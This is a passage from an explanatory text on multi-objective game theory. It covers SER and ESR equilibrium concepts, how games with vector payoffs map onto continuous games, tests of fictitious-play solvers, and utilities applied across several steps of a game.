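| **Hierarchical equilibrium under SER** | tosses a coin once, then always plays 0 or always plays 2 | tosses a coin between 0 and 2 every round | 10 and 3 |

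The hierarchical equilibrium lasts only if player two can't react. After a few rounds she will see which action player one has settled on and will want to choose the opposite one every time. The authors therefore suggest the concept for cases where players can't adjust later, such as when bidders each give an automated auctioneer a strategy for a fixed number of rounds.

### Vector games as continuous games, and back

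The reduction behind the existence theorem turns any game with vector payoffs and continuous utilities into a continuous game, meaning one with a compact set of choices for each player and continuous payoffs. Röpke and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that the reverse is possible whenever the choices form convex sets in Euclidean space. They map each player's choices one-to-one onto the mixed strategies over a finite list of actions, and use an "identity game" whose payoff vectors record each player's action. With two players and two actions each, both players receive $(1,0,0,1)$ when the first takes A and the second takes B. The expected vector then lists all the mixing probabilities, so the utility functions can compute the original payoffs from it. Mixed SER equilibria of the new game correspond to the pure equilibria of the continuous one.

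SER is much harder to handle than weighted sums because a two-by-two table with unrestricted continuous utilities can represent any continuous game in which each player picks a number from an interval. Any general theorem about SER equilibria therefore has to cover all of those games.

The translation also lets solvers from one field be used in the other. The 2023 paper adapts fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly replies to the other's past frequencies of play, and tests it on a zero-sum game where the players choose $x$ and $y$ between $-1$ and 1 and player one receives $2xy^2-x^2-y$. Over 1,000 trials it came close to the only equilibrium, $x\approx0.397$ and $y\approx0.630$, after about 100 rounds. Each round takes more computation than in ordinary fictitious play. Unless the utilities are quasi-convex, a best reply may be a mixture, and finding it requires a search for a global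 maximum.

The second test was a pricing game between two firms, which has two equilibria. In each, one firm charges about 2.17 and sells to the mass market while the other charges about 25.16. Prices in this game have no upper limit, so they had to be restricted to an interval. With prices from 1 to 30, the method found both equilibria. With a minimum price of 4, it converged to both firms charging about 22.99, which is an equilibrium of the restricted game but not of the original.

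### Utilities in games with several steps

Most of these results concern single-step games. *MOMAland* (2024), a set of test environments for learning agents with several objectives, notes that most research on such agents assumes known utility functions and has mostly considered games without states. When payoffs arrive over several steps, the utility function can be applied either to each step's payoffs or to their total, and the results can differ. Suppose a player receives $(1,0)$ at the first step and $(0,1)$ at the second, and her utility is the product of the two payoffs. Applying it at each step and adding the results gives $0+0=0$, while applying it to the total $(1,1)$ gives 1.

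Lin and colleagues define ESR for Markov games step by step, applying the utility to each step's payoffs. Each step then has an ordinary payoff, and working backwards from the last step yields an equilibrium, as it does with weighted sums. That definition suits a power plant that pays a fine for each bad day, but not a patient who cares about the total benefits and side effects of a treatment lasting several months, even if she will go through it only once. Her utility has to apply to the total, so the best action at each step can depend on the benefits and side effects she has had so far. The policies that Lin and colleagues consider depend only on the current state, so they may be too simple for her.
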